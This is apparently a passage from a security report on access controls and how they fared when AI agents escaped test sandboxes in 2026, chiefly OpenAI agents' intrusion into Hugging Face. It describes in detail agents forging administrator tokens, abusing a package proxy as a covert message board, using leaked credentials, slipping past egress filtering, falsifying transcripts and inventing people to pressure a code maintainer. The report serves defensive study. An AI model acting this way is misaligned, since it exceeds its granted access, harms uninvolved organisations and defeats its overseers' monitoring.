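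The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids the build server from forwarding the caller's token to the next service, although that would be the simplest way to identify the caller. MCP's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding can bypass limits that depend on who holds the token, make the next service's logs show the wrong source, and let someone with a stolen token extract data through the build server. The build server must instead obtain a separate token for the next service, but that token alone may not identify the original caller. @IT reports that NIST points to Transaction Tokens as one way to pass information about the original caller's permissions along a chain of calls.

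An MCP proxy can become a confused deputy if it uses a single identity at an outside service for all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may apply the approval to a different client that the user never approved. MCP therefore requires the proxy to keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and to check it before contacting the service.

An agent that takes over such a service completely has the service's own credentials and no longer needs to confuse it. Checking the original caller then helps only if the service had little authority of its own. For example, a build server with a permanent key to every repository exposes every repository to an intruder, while one that relies on its callers' credentials exposes only the callers whose credentials it currently holds.

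NIST's design principles recommend measures against the confused deputy, including least privilege, controlled delegation, and access decisions that do not depend on a model's judgement. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten principles. They fall further short when agents work across organisations. Booth and colleagues limit their first project to agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. An escaped agent that reaches another company's service is an external agent of this kind.

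### Tenants, network position and volume

Many services keep the data of several customers, or tenants, on the same machines. To separate them, the service must identify the tenant from the verified token, not from a customer number that the caller supplies, and look for data only in that tenant's part of the store. MCP's guidance applies this rule to the reference numbers that a server issues to keep track of, say, a shopping basket or an unfinished job. The server should store each number with the verified user's identity and reject it when anyone else presents it, so that an agent that guesses another customer's reference number cannot use it.

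Separating tenants at a service's interface does not help if an agent gets past that interface, so the separation must also cover the storage, temporary files and credentials that the service itself uses. When Eykholt and colleagues gained control of the container that ran the first product, a coding assistant for GitHub, they could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant. In the second product, files persisted between sessions, so one user might have found material left by another.

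A service can also accept requests only from certain places, such as the company's network or a known group of machines. It checks the address or private connection each request comes from against a list, and refuses any request whose source isn't on it. This stops a stranger on the internet from using a leaked token, but not an agent that is already inside the network or can get a machine there to relay its requests. MCP's guidance describes a similar weakness, in which a client that fetches addresses supplied by an untrusted server can end up sending requests to internal services that the network's outer controls were supposed to protect. Network position is useful as an extra condition on top of a valid token, but using it in place of a token brings back the trusted zone that zero trust was meant to shrink.

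Rate and volume limits restrict how much a caller can do in a given time. The service counts requests or bytes for each identity and delays or refuses any above the limit. This slows attempts to copy a large archive or guess a password, and gives defenders more time to notice them. But these limits don't stop a single request that deletes a database or publishes a harmful package.

How well a rate limit works depends on what the service counts. If each token is limited to 100 requests a minute, an agent with 14 tokens can send 1,400. Counting by customer would prevent this if all the tokens belonged to the same customer, but not if they came from unrelated ones. Many agents working in parallel, each with its own identity, create the same problem.

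### Human review

A service can require human approval for some actions. It stores the proposed change and applies it only after someone other than the requester has reviewed and approved it. Software teams commonly do this before merging a change into the main version of a program, and companies can do the same for releases and payments. Review can catch a harmful request that is within the requester's permissions, such as a payment to a fake supplier. It works poorly for requests to read data, which are usually too numerous to review.

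The rule gives no protection if the agent also holds a credential that can approve requests, since it can then approve its own. The reviewer must also be able to see what will happen. Eykholt and colleagues showed that an attacker could hide instructions in the formatting of a bug report, so that the model read them but the reviewer could not see them on screen. The product's developers had told the testers that a user who tagged a report for the assistant was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent," although nobody yet knew what those actions would be.

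According to @IT, NIST warns that people who see too many approval requests may start to approve them by reflex, as some already do with login prompts on their phones. NIST mentions an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" beforehand, and software stops the agent if it goes outside the plan. The plan works much like a scope and has the same weakness if it is too broad.

### Detection followed by revocation

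Revocation cancels a valid credential, but it is useful only if someone notices the misuse. The service records each use of a token, and software or staff look for unusual patterns, such as a token being used from a new place or to read far more data than before. The owner then cancels the token, ends any open sessions, and checks that the services refuse it. NIST advises organisations, in guidance on tokens reported by Help Net Security, to look for signs of stolen or forged credentials and to monitor changes in permissions. Cloud providers and customers have to coordinate some of this work, because the customer may spot the misuse while the provider controls part of the response.

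Revoking a credential cannot undo a disclosure or a deletion, and it may not take effect everywhere at once. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. To reject it sooner, the service has to consult the issuer or keep an up-to-date list of revoked tokens. The agent may also have used its access to create another credential, which would have to be revoked too.

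A small calculation shows how much the delay matters. Let *L* be the number of requests a service allows per minute, *T* the minutes left before the token expires, *d* the minutes until someone detects the misuse, and *r* the minutes that revocation then takes. If the agent has one token and cannot renew it, the number of requests it can make is at most:

L × min(T, d + r)

An agent limited to 60 requests a minute, with an hour left on its token, can make 3,600 requests if nobody notices. If detection takes 10 minutes and revocation another 5, the maximum falls to 900, but either total is too high if the agent needs only one request.

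The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents bypass their operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that one is to confirm that containment has worked before agents resume. The practices are for developers of frontier AI, who can shut down the agent itself. The owner of an outside service can usually only refuse the agent's requests, and must first recognise them among ordinary traffic.

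### One repository, two tokens

Suppose a company stores its code in separate repositories on a hosting service and gives an agent a token that can read one of them for an hour. The agent escapes from its sandbox with the token and reads that repository. It also tries to read a second repository, write to the first, and publish a release, which is a packaged version that other people will install.

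Suppose instead that the agent has found a token that a dozen of the company's automated jobs share. The token can read, write and publish in all of the company's repositories, and it never expires.

| Attempt | With the narrow token | Restriction responsible | With the broad shared token | What may still stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the first repository | Allowed | None: the request is within scope | Allowed | Volume limits and revocation can reduce how much the agent copies |
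| Read a second repository | Refused | Resource scope | Allowed | Tenant separation, if the repository belongs to another customer |
| Write to the first repository | Refused | Action scope | Allowed | Human review can keep the change out of the main version |
| Publish a release | Refused | Action scope | Allowed | Human approval, or a policy check that requires a reviewed change |

Even the narrow token lets the agent read the first repository, and no scope check can block that without also blocking the task. The other three attempts fail even if no one is watching, as long as the service applies its checks correctly and the agent cannot get a broader token.

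With the broad token, the outcome depends on restrictions outside the token, and sharing weakens several of those too. The volume limit has to be high enough for all twelve jobs together, so an intruder can do a lot before reaching it. Tying the token to one key does not help much if all twelve jobs hold a copy of that key. The service's logs show the same identity for every job, so unusual behaviour is harder to spot and trace. When the company discovers the misuse, it cannot cancel the token without stopping all twelve jobs, which gives its staff a reason to hesitate while the agent still has access.

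## July 2026: which restrictions held and which failed after OpenAI's agents escaped

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents encountered most of the restrictions described above, some at OpenAI's own services and some at other companies'. OpenAI's technical report describes what the agents did inside and outside their sandbox. Hugging Face published two accounts. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew which model had driven the attack, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a technical timeline.

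### May to early July: misuse of the package proxy

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It could not reach them because OpenAI had blocked its internet access, so it tried to make the package proxy fetch outside material. The attempt failed but left a file in the proxy's storage. OpenAI's timeline lists one earlier file, from 20 April. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the proxy asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the proxy became a message board. The agents did not need a flaw in the proxy to do this, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them leave notes.

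By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them choose where the proxy sent its requests, and they used it to reach the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated project, which had web access through an approved cache, found six Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed online. They used the tokens to create a Hugging Face repository and run a small relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but other agents did much the same thing on a larger scale six weeks later.

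On 26 June, agents used a forged token to become administrators of the proxy. One of them created a permanent account, and by 29 June agents were running their own commands inside the proxy. Their activity disabled the proxy on 4 July. OpenAI brought a rebuilt proxy online on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations the next day.

### 8 to 13 July: the intrusion at Hugging Face

The rebuilt proxy kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site through a flaw that OpenAI had not known about. Later that day, agents set up a new message board in the proxy. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents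 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On 9 July the agents gained access to two services outside OpenAI. They took full control of the container running the unauthenticated application on Modal. They also gained access to an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, whose credentials were in a public archive, and used the account to store tools and, later, stolen credentials. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

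Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially made dataset to Hugging Face. When a worker, one of the programs that process datasets there, opened it, a flaw caused the worker to return some of its files, including production credentials. At 16:07 an agent used a second flaw to run a command on a worker. Starting with code running on a single worker, the agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. In total, they ran code on 41 workers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.

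Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these took place on 11 July. The agents used the 3,779 actions on 9 July to escape and set up remote control. Dubach, writing on a personal website, therefore distinguishes the length of the whole campaign from the roughly two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

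### 16 to 20 July: discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July agents in new test runs broke into more of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and an alert at 12:03 led to an investigation. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

Early on 20 July they shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then linked the activity to Hugging Face, blocked all ExploitGym runs, and cut the research environment off from the package proxy. It made the incident public on 21 July.

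### How well the evidence supports this account

Evidence from both OpenAI and Hugging Face connects OpenAI's agents to the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's proxy and the same Organization 1 account.

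SC Media's *Dead drops in public* also provides outside evidence for part of the intrusion. It describes 544 objects that a threat-monitoring team catalogued from two public repositories the agents had used for storage. The team retrieved 510 of them, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads span less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July, but the agents were extending their access during that time.

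Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Their work mostly covers 7 to 13 July, so it leaves out the training incidents in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

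Wijk and colleagues' findings differ from OpenAI's on two points. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but investigators need logs that the agents cannot alter.

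The evidence is weakest on what the agents did not do. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, and Hugging Face and Modal make reassuring statements about their own platforms. OpenAI and Hugging Face both brought in outside specialists, but each company is reporting on itself and has a commercial interest in reporting little harm. A search that finds no damage is also weaker evidence that a control worked than a record of the control refusing a request.

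### The restrictions one by one

| Restriction | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of a worker machine's temporary credential at Hugging Face | The agent could read details of its own machine and workload, but the cluster refused wider listings and secrets | Held |
| Network limits on Hugging Face's main database | They blocked the agents' connection attempts | Held |
| Isolation between Modal and its customers' applications | Agents took over one customer's application, but Modal says they did not compromise the platform | Held, according to Modal |
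| Protection of public models, datasets and Spaces on Hugging Face | Hugging Face found no tampering | No harm found, but no record of a refused attempt |
| OpenAI's outbound network block | It refused an agent, which then went through the package proxy | Held for a time |
| The rebuilt proxy's limits on outside addresses | Three attempts failed on 6 July, and one succeeded on 8 July | Held for a time |
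| The rebuilt proxy's limits on administrator rights | Attempts failed after 9 July, and agents succeeded on 13 July | Held for a time |
| The proxy credential that many workloads shared | Agents used it to exchange messages and as a step towards administrator rights | Failed |
| Authentication by user token at Hugging Face | Agents found 14 working tokens in public | Failed |
| Rules on which workloads Hugging Face's clusters would start | Some were missing, and agents started their own workloads | Failed |
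| Network protection of Hugging Face's source code | Agents joined the private network with a stolen key | Failed |
| Review of a change to a private repository | Nobody merged the draft, but no one has been named as having closed it | Unclear |

### Refusals that held

The clearest refusal came when an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, presented a worker machine's temporary credential to the cluster. The cluster accepted the credential as genuine but refused requests outside its narrow scope. This limited what the agent could do even though it had already escaped one company's sandbox and was running code inside another company's production systems.

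That refusal blocked only one route. Workers also had service-account tokens, which their programs use to identify themselves to the cluster. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent running OpenAI's other model, an internal research model, used one of these tokens to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, the agent listed about 54 cluster destinations and gained an administrator's view of one cluster's contents. An agent that controls a machine can try every credential on it, so restricting one credential does little if another grants broad access.

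Hugging Face's main database accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses, and these limits blocked the agents' attempts, according to *Hugging Face Breach*, an analysis by the security vendor SOC Prime that draws on Hugging Face's timeline. SOC Prime reports that the agents reached a separate internal database behind the dataset service, although OpenAI's first announcement had said that its models breached the production database.

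OpenAI's timeline shows that the agents had production database credentials by the afternoon of 12 July, but it does not specify which database. If the credentials were for the main database, the network limits worked as a second layer, stopping agents that already had what they needed to authenticate.

The evidence from Modal is more limited. The agents had full control inside one customer's container, and Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that Hugging Face also says Modal's own infrastructure was never compromised. Neither statement establishes how hard the agents tried to leave the container. They may have had little reason to, because it already gave them what they wanted, a machine with internet access. They used it to relay requests and run much of the attack on Hugging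 Face. Modal's isolation protected its own systems and other customers, but not third parties such as Hugging Face.

Hugging Face found that nobody had tampered with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small hosted applications), and that its container images and published packages were clean. But this was a preliminary finding, published on 16 July while the company was still assessing the effect on customers. According to the later timeline quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the security benchmarks, and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. The only customer records they read were operational metadata about searches. Even that access means InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* goes too far in reporting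 that customer data "remained untouched".

The agents also used public parts of Hugging Face throughout the attack, passing commands through one public dataset and storing stolen files in others. The finding of no tampering can therefore mean only that they did not alter other people's public content.

It also does not show that a control protected that content. The agents were trying to pass a test, and damaging a popular model would not have helped them. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. An attacker trying to spread harmful code would have tested Hugging Face's publishing controls more severely.

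Inside OpenAI, from 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted container image in the package proxy's store with one that it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run the replacement. A test system could have run the replacement automatically the next time it started or restarted that container, so the lack of harm may have been luck.

### Restrictions that held for a time

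The network block that refused an agent's outbound connection on 9 July still worked after the agent had taken over the machine beneath the sandbox, so it did not depend entirely on the sandbox. But the package proxy had its own route to the internet, and OpenAI had adequately secured only the direct route.

OpenAI had rebuilt the proxy, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the weak points it knew of, and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but the agents got through on 8 July. The agents in the cyber evaluations faced these measures for less time than the dates suggest, because those evaluations did not resume until 7 July.

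The agents took longer to get administrator rights. On 9 July the rebuilt proxy issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not identified themselves, which partly undid the removal of the shared credential. The agents tried to turn this basic access into administrator rights and failed. On 13 July they exploited another flaw to run their own code in the proxy and stole the key it used to sign tokens. With that key they could make an administrator token that the proxy accepted.

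OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the proxy had more. In his blog post *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a later version of the proxy credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities. The agents may not have used all eight, but the number helps explain why closing the known routes gained OpenAI only days.

The limits on administrator rights held for more than three and a half days, which could have given OpenAI's responders valuable time. The intrusion at Hugging Face began during that period. However, OpenAI's report lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, so the responders did not use the delay. Some other delays were too short to help. On 19 July, an attempt to attach a copy of a machine's disk to a workload in OpenAI's cloud environment failed, but an attempt with a second workload succeeded shortly afterwards.

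### Credentials that gave away too much

The shared proxy credential let agents leave each other notes in May, and in June they used it to begin the forgery that made them administrators. Removing the credential did not end the messaging. Wijk and colleagues explain that after the rebuild, agents could still post with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, because the proxy was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against shared components of this kind in their principle of least common mechanism. These messages let agents pass on credentials and working methods, so an agent could begin where another had stopped.

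Authentication could not help because the 14 user tokens were valid and their accounts had permission to write to Hugging Face. Limiting the tokens' scope could not have stopped the first disclosure of files either, unless it blocked uploads entirely. Uploading a dataset is an ordinary request, but when Hugging Face's worker opened the dataset, it used its own permissions to read files that the uploader had no right to see. The worker was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The fix therefore had to be made in the worker, and Hugging Face has since closed the flaws.

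InfoQ describes two weaknesses in Hugging Face's clusters that turned a breach of one worker into a much larger one. The clusters lacked admission policies, the rules that determine which new workloads a cluster will accept, so the agents could start self-restarting workloads across 11 machines. A single stored secret also contained 136 production keys, so one successful read gave the agents access to many systems. Hugging Face added stricter admission controls after the incident.

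The company protected its source code with a network restriction as well as credentials. Only machines on its virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted network for approved devices, could reach the repositories. At 20:18 on 11 July, agents took a key for adding devices to the VPN from secrets in a cluster they had already breached. At 22:59 on 12 July, they used the key to connect the container on Modal to the VPN, and within two hours they were downloading source code.

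The VPN key was stored in the clusters, so anyone who broke into the clusters could also join the private network. This was a common-cause failure rather than a failure of two separate layers. Almost 27 hours passed between the theft of the key and its first successful use to join the network. Revoking the key during that time, or requiring a person to approve each new device, could have kept the container out.

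The agents also stole material that Hugging Face used to sign tokens for its storage service. They used it to forge a token and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. As in the attack on government email described earlier, checking the signature could not detect the forgery because the token was signed with the real key.

### The draft change that nobody merged

On 13 July the agents used a stolen key to modify one of Hugging Face's private repositories and propose a change to it. OpenAI says the proposal was a draft, and that it was closed and its branch deleted without a merge, release or production deployment. OpenAI does not say who closed it. A Hugging Face employee may have noticed it, or an agent may have withdrawn it, since noze lists cleanup among that day's activities. So it is unclear whether human review stopped the change, or whether the agents ever meant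 anyone to merge it.

Review would have come too late to stop part of the attack, because opening the draft started the repository's automated checks, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal over the network. Many software teams run such checks before a person looks at a proposed change. Approval rules can protect the main version of a program but leave the system that runs the checks exposed, so that system also needs narrow credentials and limited network access.

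### Missed alerts and revoked credentials

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package proxy both as a message board and as a way into other systems. They identified the problem within a day of the agents becoming administrators, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

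The next alert came on 5 July, after the proxy had failed. This time, responders found the permanent account the agents had created and evidence that the agents had full control of the proxy. The responders took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board, and the cyber evaluations were running again two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

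OpenAI has since begun monitoring models' reasoning, and it also says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after it knew what to look for. Another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the staff had an alert and a largely correct explanation.

Even on 19 July, when OpenAI did stop the runs, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, and gained full control of a machine in the research cluster. The previous section's formula gives detection and revocation times equal weight, and in this case most of the recorded damage came after detection.

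Hugging Face detected the intrusion when a system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several signals. By then the agents had spent a weekend moving through its clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker. A restriction meant for attackers also hindered its investigators. Commercial models refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands, so the team ran an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines.

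Hugging Face then revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken. According to the summary of OpenAI's Black Hat talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI called Hugging Face on 20 July about the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that they were already revoked. In its technical report, OpenAI says this of two specific credentials.

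It is hard to tell whether revocation ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July. Some agents may have stopped because their test runs ended, regardless of what Hugging Face did.

Revoking those two credentials did make the stolen copies useless to any agent that found them later. OpenAI had not revoked the key that agents stole from its package proxy on 13 July. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found the key material in a part of the proxy's storage that anyone on the research network could read without logging in. They used it to make a new administrator token, which the proxy accepted.

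## Other escapes in 2026, and the limits of relying on outsiders' defences

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, but its restrictions helped contain OpenAI's agents. Several other organisations ended up in the same position during 2026. In most of these cases, the agent did not have to break out of a sandbox because its operator had left it with internet access, on purpose or by mistake. The agent went beyond the limits of its task, and the next restriction it met belonged to another organisation.

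| Case | Boundary crossed | Restriction met next, and who ran it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, 25 to 28 July | Limits of the task; internet access was open on purpose | Code review by the maintainer of a public software project | The maintainer refused the harmful code |
| Australian health data, 19 June | Limits of a research task | Access controls at two government agencies | One held, and the agent got round the other |
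| Harmful package from an Anthropic test | Limits of a simulated exercise; internet access was open by mistake | Sign-up checks at email and phone services, then the package registry's security systems | The registry removed the package after about an hour; it had run on 15 systems |
| Break-ins during other Anthropic and OpenAI tests | The same | Logins and web applications of the companies attacked | The agents got in; neither developer reports a refusal |
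| German programming wiki, spring and summer | OpenAI's restriction on posting to the internet | Page deletions by the wiki's moderators | An agent posted a workaround |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | OpenAI's network filtering | No refusal reported at the outside chatbot | The chatbot answered |

### Code that a maintainer refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two such ranges. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. No agent tried to break out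 of the virtual machines that separated it from AISI's other systems, so AISI does not class the case as a sandbox escape.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort. An agent running Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in its commentary on the case that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created.

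Automated checks were less effective. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six providers of network services and solved four puzzles meant to keep programs out, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The attack it then prepared failed because of a mistake in its own set-up. OpenAI (2026) adds that the model reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had carelessly left in public view, and so gained the access the token allowed.

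GitHub's network restrictions helped indirectly. The Mythos 5 agent used an anonymity network to get past some of them, and that unusual traffic set off AISI's alarm on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A less careful or busier maintainer might have accepted the change.

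### Two Australian agencies

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending looked for data on Australian government websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age does not report what stopped it. The agent then turned to a different agency, Services Australia, which runs a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Officials said that the portal also refused the agent at first, but that the agent got round the refusal and read non-public files, as BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports.

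The first agency's defence protected only that agency. It may even have led the agent to turn to the second agency, since the agent still needed an answer to its task.

The damage was small mainly because the portal held aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August but wrote to the agency only on 10 September, 83 days after the event, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

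Early accounts of such incidents can understate their severity. In September, officials said the model's contact with three other government websites was authorised and involved only public information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites.

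### A package registry and some weak passwords

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had supplied the environments. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

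In one run, Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, but email services required a phone number, and it could not raise the money to pay for one. Eventually it found an email provider that let it register without a phone number. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, without anyone at Anthropic knowing it was there.

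This is the clearest case in which an outsider's automated control cut an attack short, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run the package. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. Running the package exposed the company's credentials, which the agent used to get further into the company's infrastructure. The company had restricted what could reach its customers from the public registry, but apparently had not restricted its scanner's access to company secrets.

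The models met hardly any resistance in the other two incidents. In four runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company because its web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic attributes the break-ins to basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords and services that required no login. Anthropic does not report how many of the other targets the model tried to enter or what access their defences blocked, so we can't conclude that those defences held.

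The research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised the same thing and carried on. It is good when a model stops by itself, but its decision provides no evidence about the defences it would have met next. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had detected anything.

In an Irregular test, one of OpenAI's models attacked a real website for the same two reasons: an internet connection that should not have existed and a fictional target that shared its name with a real domain. The model found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI does not report any restriction that slowed it down.

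### Services with no reason to refuse

Between spring and summer, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a little-used German wiki about programming, to exchange test answers and advice on getting round their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they posted 18,000 messages over six weeks from an environment that OpenAI had intended to prevent such posts. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over about two months, based on a report by independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective.

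The agents only needed to be able to reach the wiki, because anyone may edit it. In June its moderators began to delete the pages, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, the agents' operator stopped misuse that the moderators had only hindered.

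Two days later Nolan reported, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026), that agents had also posted messages and shared data on sites other than the wiki. Satter and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, judge that this behaviour falls short of hacking and is in some ways closer to spam. That seems a fair description of each post, but people who had no part in the tests still had to clean up.

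In the case of 20 September, an OpenAI agent had a search task in training and could use only a stored copy of the web. It tried to contact a public chatbot, but OpenAI's web proxy blocked the request. The agent then found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached the chatbot through it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). After the chatbot answered a trial question, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four asked how to get further onto the internet.

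The chatbot's operator had no reason to refuse these questions, so the only restrictions that mattered were OpenAI's. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

### Whether an outsider's defences count as a layer

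An evaluator, meaning any organisation that runs such a test, might list the sandbox, the egress control and the monitoring as the layers between an agent and serious harm. It might also list the security that banks, hospitals and software registries have of their own. Those defences exist, and they look like a good extra layer because other people built them and a flaw in the evaluator's network will not switch them off.

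But those other people have not agreed to be relied on as a safeguard. The maintainer who turned down Mythos 5's code was unknowingly the last safeguard in a British government test. An organisation that hires testers to attack its systems can set limits, choose the hours and warn its staff. The organisations in the 2026 cases had no chance to do this, and several learned they had been involved weeks or months later.

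An evaluator also cannot check an outsider's defences in advance. It can attack its own package proxy before a test to see whether the proxy holds, but attacking a stranger's portal is the harm it wants to avoid. By contrast, a case inside OpenAI involved the company's own machines. When OpenAI replayed some earlier internal runs to try out new monitoring, a model it was testing connected to other machines belonging to the employee the model worked for, but failed to connect to those of other employees. Because OpenAI owns all of these machines, it can find out why those attempts failed, fix whatever allowed the others to succeed, and run the same test again.

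Outside defences vary widely in strength, and an agent can influence which ones it meets, so their average strength is misleading. If nine in ten organisations have sound security, an agent that moves on after each refusal may still reach the one that doesn't, much as the agent in Australia moved from one agency to the next.

An escape also creates work for outsiders even when their defences succeed, while the evaluator gets the test results. Someone has to read the false messages, delete the pages, replace the credentials and establish what the agent saw. At Services Australia, for example, security analysts worked on the notification overnight.

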